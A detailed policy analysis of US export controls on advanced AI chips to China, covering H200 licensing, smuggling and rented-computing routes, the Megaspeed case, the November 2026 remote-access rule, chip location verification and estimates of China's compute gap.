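In 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips still need a licence for export to China, but officials now review some applications case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its memory.

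| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 3A090 thresholds |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Under both ceilings |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Under both ceilings |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Under both ceilings |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Over both ceilings; denial presumed |

The ceilings sit just above the MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD. A chip under both ceilings gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also meets several conditions:

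- The sale must not delay orders from customers in the United States or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, the limit is 500,000.
- The buyer must not be a military user or give military users remote access. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.
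- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample of each batch.

The volume limit also prevents Nvidia from using this route for another chip made only for China, because a chip with no American sales has a limit of zero.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Officials still presume they will deny a licence for direct shipments from Taiwan to China, and for sales to a Chinese company's data centre in another country. H200s bound for China therefore have to go from Taiwan to the United States first, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

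Several of the security conditions depend on promises. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security, but the rule sets no minimum standard for it. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, an approved buyer with a large cloud business, from publishing the weights of any model it trained on the chips. BIS would struggle to enforce this because it is hard to tell from a published model which chips trained it.

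Washington approved the sale of far more AI chips to China than China received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the period as six months. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself forbid exports, but the approvals are somewhat at odds with a rule that excludes military users.

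In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was probably Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under Chinese import licences. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

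AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but she did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

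The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the revenue. Kessler's statement implies that nearly all of those chips arrived after mid-July, but the quarter's revenue of $2.4 billion would then be only $4,000 per chip, and an H200 costs many times that. At an illustrative price of $30,000, that revenue would represent about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high.

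### Subsidiaries of listed companies

Performance thresholds cover only the most powerful chips. The Entity List matters more for weaker chips, because a listed buyer may need a licence even for ordinary servers. Traditionally, the list has applied only to the organisations it names, so a listed company could buy through a legally distinct subsidiary.

BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the affiliates rule. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that the rule covered foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by organisations on the Entity List or certain other US lists. Each company became subject to the strictest licence conditions that applied to any of its listed owners. If a listed Chinese laboratory owned 60 per cent of a distributor in Singapore, exports to the distributor would need the same licences as exports to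 the laboratory. Exporters would have to investigate who owned each buyer instead of searching for the buyer's name on a list.

The rule applied for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return on that date. Until then, the Singapore distributor can generally buy uncontrolled servers without a licence, unless it is on a list itself.

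China matched this by extending the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two months from 10 November 2026. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry did so to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks. The affiliates rule seems to have become negotiable in those talks, which makes it a poor basis for long-term security planning.

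The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because exporters already need a licence to sell 3A090 chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, whether or not the parent is on a list.

### What a fixed threshold leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, which matters most for training. When a model answers a single user, memory speed usually matters more, because the chip has to read the weights again for each small piece of text. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, can produce at most about 57 pieces of text per second (4,000 ÷ 70). An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can produce at most about 48. The H20 is therefore faster at this task, although its TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of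 the weights for all of them.

BIS has controlled high-bandwidth memory as a separate product, under 3A090.c, since December 2024. The control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. The January 2026 rule sets a memory bandwidth limit for the whole package, but officials use it only to decide how to review licence applications for chips that already need a licence.

Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, but the thresholds have not included the speed of this exchange since 2023. The H20 can exchange data with neighbouring chips as fast as the H100 can. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report this speed and have a laboratory check it, but sets no maximum.

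In 2023, BIS asked for comments on a more ambitious idea, chips that work well only in small groups. Up to 256 of them could exchange data freely, but their connection to anything outside the group would be limited to one gigabyte per second. Customers could then train small and medium-sized models but not the largest ones, and BIS could exempt the chips from licensing. The design would have to resist tampering by an owner with plenty of time and money. The 2025 text of 3A090 contains no exemption for such chips.

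Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so about seven H20s match the TPP of one H100. An H20 uses up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the H20s need nearly four times as much electricity for the same amount of calculation, plus more space and more connections. A threshold on individual chips therefore makes a large cluster more expensive but does not prevent one. The density test does not stop buyers from combining very small chips either, because 3A090 does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, however dense they are.

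The limits also become outdated as chips improve. When BIS set the threshold at 4,800, it was just below the TPP of the A100, one of the best chips then available. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, has a TPP more than seven times the threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, it covers a growing share of ordinary products, so licensing work increases and exporters lose more sales. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers do more with chips below it. BIS can change the threshold, but raising it lifts controls on chips that were worth controlling a few years earlier and may still be.

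BIS has scheduled increases to only one of these limits. The transistor limit that factories use for products without high-bandwidth memory rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Congress may make the other limits harder to adjust. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, would write existing performance limits into statute. This would stop an administration from relaxing them in return for trade concessions, but BIS would need Congress to update any that became outdated.

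## Resale, smuggling and rented computing abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips directly can still try to get access to them through another country. It can buy them from a reseller, have a foreign subsidiary buy them, or rent time on chips that someone else owns. Most of the evidence concerns China, but buyers from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo can use the same routes.

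### Three routes to the same chips

Resale usually starts with a lawful purchase. For example, a company in Southeast Asia buys servers from a distributor and resells them, often through several other firms, until they reach a buyer who could not have got a licence. Smugglers hide that buyer behind the intermediaries or misdescribe the goods. The last shipment breaks American law because it is an unlicensed re-export, but each earlier sale can look ordinary, and the first seller may not know where the servers went.

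A Chinese internet company can get chips without smuggling by setting up a firm in Malaysia that buys them and runs them there. BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports that, until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, exporters were unsure whether the requirement had survived the AI Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips companies exported in the year before the guidance. BIS did not try to undo those sales. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the regulations could keep using the chips they had.

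Renting was the easiest route because it was mostly legal. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent thousands of H100s to a company in Beijing that could not have bought one. As a narrow exception, BIS warned in a May 2025 policy statement that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

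| Route | Where the chips end up | Who owns them | US licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | China | The barred user | Yes, since 2022 |
| Foreign subsidiary | A third country | The barred user's subsidiary | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Rental | A third country | An independent data centre | Rarely, until November 2026 |

Resale, smuggling and rented computing abroad are hard to tell apart from outside. A data center in Malaysia may belong to a Malaysian company with Malaysian customers, to a Malaysian company with one large Chinese customer, or to a firm that a Chinese parent controls through two holding companies. Its servers may also be awaiting shipment to China.

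### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese customers obtain controlled chips. According to AiSeek's digest of news reports, *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

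The investigation then appears to have stalled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) summarises press reports that the Commerce Department paused it after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. It also summarises reports that the department delayed for months a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. These reports come from unnamed officials during a power struggle between departments. Even if the order of events is right, it does not prove that Nvidia's contacting BIS caused the pause.

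In early November 2026 leaks revealed a relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and described her as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, which he disputes. He resigned at the board's request. Within days BIS released its rule on rented computing, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule can hardly have originated with the scandal, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes officials completing a long-expected measure. In the same week the Commerce and Justice departments announced that the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

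On 23 November BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The filing came hours after Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The seven companies now need a licence for every item subject to American export law, including ordinary servers and software, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a significant risk that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not assert that any diversion took place, and it did not have to, because American law lets it list a company on the basis of risk alone.

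Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said publicly in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that by the time he testified on 3 December, he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) adds that he defended Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Senators indicated that they would continue their own inquiry.

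As of early December, there was a criminal investigation and an administrative judgement of risk, but no public finding that Megaspeed broke the law. The company denies wrongdoing. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that Singapore's investigation is also still open. The dollar figures also come from press reports. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone on to China. A headline in The Information refers to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China.

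Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends partly on what it did with the chips. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, BIS's opinions suggest that this was generally lawful at the time. If it sent them to China without a licence, it broke the law, and only this would be "chip smuggling", the phrase much of the coverage uses. Megaspeed may also have needed a licence to buy the chips if its ultimate parent was in China. The Entity List notice gives "7Road International" as another name for its Singapore and Thai companies, and Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese games company.

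### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has counted the diverted chips, and the published estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

Court cases are good evidence of chip smuggling, but they cover only smugglers who were caught, so they give a minimum for the total. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips.

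The Financial Times looked for evidence of sales inside China in sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the deals. Its *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) found at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. At $60,000 for each of the newest chips, again an illustrative price, this comes to about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year. The figure may include chips that never arrived, because contracts show only what resellers agreed to sell, and it leaves out deals that left no documents.

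*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, uses reported cases and other public evidence to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The width of that range is probably more informative than the median, because it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

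SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip supply and data centres, gives the highest estimate of diverted computing, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts of power, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and a newer chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 newer chips. Grunewald and Fist's estimate covers only one year, whereas capacity normally builds up over several. Three years at their median would give 420,000 chips, so the SemiAnalysis estimate is still about twice as high.

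In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its sales to customers in Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2 per cent of sales. Large companies often pay through a Singapore office for servers that go to Taiwan, the United States or elsewhere, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling, although some commentators took the 18 per cent figure as a sign of it.

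At least tens of thousands of chips a year have probably reached China illegally, and the number could be several times that. The Megaspeed reports suggest that a single company could greatly affect the total. If Megaspeed spent all $12 billion on chips at $30,000 each, it bought 400,000 of them, nearly three times the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Investigators are still trying to establish whether those chips went to China, and so belong in the total, or stayed abroad for rent.

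### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on rented computing, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The rule took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

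BIS did not overturn its opinion of 2009. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. The new section 744.24 of the regulations applies to the chips instead, and requires a licence to send them to a data centre, or to keep using them there, for a prohibited purpose. A supplier or data-centre operator can work through it in six steps:

1. **Is the hardware covered?** The control applies to 3A090 chips, to computers that contain them, and to related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
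2. **Is there an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country?** In American export law a new use or a new user counts as a transfer, even if the machine stays where it is.
3. **Who is the customer?** The control covers companies with their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
4. **How much computing power does the customer get?** The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips.
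5. **Does the supplier or operator know?** Awareness of a high probability is enough.
6. **Is the computing for a commercial recommender system?** If so, no licence is necessary.

Suppose a Malaysian operator with 5,000 H100s rents 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The control covers the subsidiary because of where its parent is headquartered, but 500 × 15,832 is about 7.9 million TPP, so the operator does not need a licence. The customer then asks for 300 more. That would bring the total to 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million, so the operator must apply to BIS before agreeing, even if it bought the chips lawfully years ago from a distributor that asked no questions. The distributor has not broken the rules if it had no reason, at the time of the sale, to expect such a rental.

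The operator cannot avoid the threshold by supplying the extra 300 chips from a second building. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data as one. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content also does not apply.

It is less clear whether officials should count customers separately or together, because BIS refers at one point to computing power for "an entity" and at another to "companies". If they count each customer separately, one site could rent 750 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. If they add the customers together, the operator would need a licence as soon as it took on a second company. A Chinese developer could also rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected operators, none of which would know about the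 others. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to combine the chips in one large training run, but the developer could run finished models on all of them.

The parent-company test depends on where a company is headquartered, whereas Anthropic's sales policy depends on share ownership. A start-up with Chinese founders and investors, a Singapore headquarters and no parent company seems to fall outside the test. BIS expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control, so a nominal headquarters in Singapore should not be enough to avoid the test, though actually moving management and staff there might be.

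Officials will consider applications to rent chips case by case, but under a January 2026 rule they presume denial when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to buy them (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company would therefore have a better chance of approval if it rented chips in a Malaysian town than if its subsidiary bought the same number there.

Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For a company that must replace its chips every few years, losing access to new ones could be worse than a fine. BIS also makes assertions about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster says are open to challenge. These assertions may matter to Megaspeed and others in a similar position.

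The second part of the rule addresses resale by requiring a licence for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. American companies are exempt from this part only, provided the exporter files the required reports. An American cloud company can import chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one if it knows that the site will rent more computing power than the threshold to a Chinese company. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

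### What fits under the threshold

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives about 758 chips. The threshold also translates directly into calculating speed, whatever the chip, because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 750,000 trillion operations per second (7.5 × 10¹⁷). Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and developers often achieve about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed in training, which leaves 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The training time is then:

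time = training compute ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.9 days | 1.9 days |
| 10²⁴ | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10²⁵ | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10²⁶ | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The last column assumes the same 40 per cent utilisation and that the developer can do all the work with lower-precision numbers. This is difficult, so real times would fall between the two columns.

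No serious competitor would spend ten years training a model, so the threshold does keep a Chinese developer from training a model of 10²⁶ FLOP on a single rented cluster without a licence. It is much less restrictive for models that need a tenth or a hundredth of that computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training of a model that was among the best open-weight models of its time. DeepSeek used H800s, the version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which calculates just as fast. The same run would take 153 days on 758 chips.

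Using an existing model takes far less computing power. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A cluster just under the threshold could run 47 copies, each serving many users at once. That would be more than enough for a hacking campaign like the one of 2025, or for the few days of further training needed to remove a model's safeguards. The rule doesn't cover criminals without a parent company in an embargoed country, however much computing power they use. BIS lists cyber-espionage and weapons development among its reasons for the rule, but in practice the threshold restricts large-scale training by China's technology companies and does little about misuse by smaller groups.

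### Who checks the customers

The rule makes data centre operators do most of the policing. They have an advantage over chip sellers because they meter each customer's use and can calculate the TPP exactly. They also deal with their customers every month, whereas a chip seller may never hear from a buyer again.

The provider must find out who the customer is, who owns it, and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Banks routinely run know-your-customer checks like this, and the weak points are familiar from their experience. Ownership records in some countries are secret or out of date. A customer may also be a middleman that rents computing in bulk and resells it. The rule covers indirect access, so the provider also has to ask about the middleman's customers, although it has no contract with them and cannot easily verify the answers.

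BIS considered a different approach in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That proposal was better suited to preventing misuse because it covered customers of any size from any country. But it would not have bound an independent Malaysian provider, so a customer who objected to the checks could have gone to one. The 2026 rule does cover such a provider, through its chips, but requires information only about customers linked to embargoed countries.

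American officials can inspect a foreign data centre only if the host government agrees, and according to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025. Comparing the number of servers in a hall with the invoices works well as a check for smuggling. It is much less useful for detecting illegal renting, because the servers are where they should be and the evidence is in the provider's customer accounts.

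More inspectors would help, but the Megaspeed case suggests that staffing was not the only problem. Officials inspected a site in June 2025 and interviewed the chief executive, but BIS did not list the company until 17 months later. If the reports of a pause are accurate, the delay came from decisions in Washington.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip could report its own position. Satellite navigation works badly inside a data centre, and false signals can fool it, so most proposals measure the delay of a message instead. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes the method. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server.

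Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres, so the chip cannot be in China.

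A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its secret key and putting the key in a device near the server. That is difficult if the key is well protected, but perhaps not impossible for a state. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because a congested network at an honest data centre would also cause it.

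This accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building in Johor it is in. It would be most useful for deciding where to send scarce inspectors. If 950 chips in a shipment of 1,000 respond quickly and 50 do not respond at all, the officer for Southeast Asia can start with those 50.

Nvidia has resisted compulsory controls inside its chips. Reber (2025), its chief security officer, argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that hackers could exploit any built-in means of outside control, and that it would damage trust in American technology. The argument is strong against a switch that lets a government disable a chip, but weaker against a location check in which the chip sends a signed reply to a message, because the reply gives nobody control over the chip and reveals nothing about the customer's work. A regular record of where a company's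 chips are, and when they are offline, is still commercially sensitive. Foreign buyers may also doubt that the function only checks location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, and Nvidia denied that they existed.

Reuters (2025), in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, reports that Nvidia has built its own optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Honest operators may well want it to keep track of their equipment, but smugglers would not install it, so it helps enforcement only if sellers or regulators make it a condition of supply.

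None of this addresses renting. A chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing uses over a network would pass every location check.

### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory. That version would give the Commerce Department six months after enactment to require a location mechanism in advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that somebody had tampered with the mechanism. Chips already abroad would remain untracked unless their owners accepted a software update, which smugglers would refuse.

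The Remote Access Security Act would address rented computing by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require a licence for remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. BIS's new rule already does part of what the bill was meant to do, but its legal basis is narrower because it depends on the export or transfer of a chip abroad. The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never left the United States. The bill would let BIS control such rentals and would make a rule on remote access harder to challenge in court.

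Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Rhodium Group thinks policy will most likely stay muddled, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. It argues that any coherent approach, strict or permissive, requires the government to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access first.

### Singapore, Malaysia and the cloud companies

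Singapore's government has said that it is not bound to enforce other countries' unilateral export rules, but that it will not let companies use Singapore to evade them by deception. Prosecutors acted on that basis in February 2025, when they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The case involved $390 million worth of servers that went on to Malaysia. Such fraud is a crime in Singapore regardless of what American law requires. This approach would not catch a company that openly rents chips to Chinese customers, because it deceives no one.

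Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, to notify the government at least 30 days ahead and obtain a permit. This gives Malaysian customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment to China, which an American rule alone could not do. The requirement does not restrict how foreigners use chips that stay in Malaysia. Malaysia would lose some of its income from hosting data centres if Chinese customers left, and Washington's threat of import restrictions and tighter licensing seems intended to outweigh that loss.

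American cloud companies with data centres in the five countries gain an advantage over local competitors, which must now wait for a licence for each purchase of advanced chips. Any operator with large Chinese customers, American or not, must apply for a licence, reduce the service or drop the customer. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power. Separation would make compliance easier to demonstrate. It could also let an operator argue that its sites are not linked and that each therefore has its own allowance of 12,000,000 TPP.

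## What the chip controls have achieved and cost

The chip controls could have left China with less computing power without much slowing its development of AI models, and slower development there would not necessarily make misuse rarer. The evidence is fairly good on computing power and mixed on models. There is hardly any direct evidence on misuse, so the argument has to rest on what it takes to run a model and how models spread.

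### China's shortage of chips

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They examined the cooling units on each building, because these show how much power the servers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, and three of them appeared to be running. From estimates of Huawei's sales over time, they concluded that the three hold about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C calculates about 0.76 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, so the site has roughly the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

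Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site in August 2024 was a Google site equivalent to 80,000 H100s. Horinger reached that size two years later.

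A country could make up for small sites by building many of them, but production figures also show a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI's full report puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

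Epoch AI attributes much of this to export controls. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit for now. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or got through smuggling, and half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

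Electricity and buildings are less of a problem. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the power capacity of all data centres, including those not built for AI, at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 gigawatts in China, a ratio of little more than two to one.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. American companies might have bought far more chips than Chinese ones anyway, and Beijing has caused part of the present shortage itself by holding back imports of H200s that Washington had approved. The totals are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like know-your-customer checks. Still, Huawei's dependence on stockpiled and smuggled parts is good evidence that the controls have reduced China's supply.

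### The American lead to 2030

Rhodium Group compared two American policies in December 2026. It used the ratio of AI computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese firms. This ratio is much smaller than the one between Nvidia and Huawei, partly because Chinese firms also use American chips.

Under the "transactional" policy, Chinese firms may rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US government enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. Rhodium combined each policy with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. Both policy scenarios assume that the government can close the existing routes around its controls, which it has not managed so far.

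| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the United States' lead over China in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030, its benefit over the transactional policy depends on how well China's factories do. If they do badly, the US lead is more than three times as large under strict enforcement as under the transactional policy. If they do well, the lead is 5 times under strict enforcement and 3 times under the transactional policy.

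The table treats American policy and Chinese production as independent, but critics of the controls say that strict controls drive China to build its own industry. If they are right, the fair comparison is between strict enforcement with strong Chinese production and the transactional policy with weak production. The lead in 2030 is fivefold in both cases, so strict enforcement would have produced a larger lead for a few years, but not by 2030.

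Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even if Huawei delivers on its plans. This forecast makes weak production look more likely. Other Chinese chip designers also need memory and advanced factories.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In early December 2026 the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that the Kimi model ranked twelfth in the world on this index, down from fourth before Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October. The new tests added real software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions.

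Users see a much smaller difference. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives the ratings for 16 to 22 November, when a Google model led with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. On a standard Elo scale, a 39-point lead means users prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

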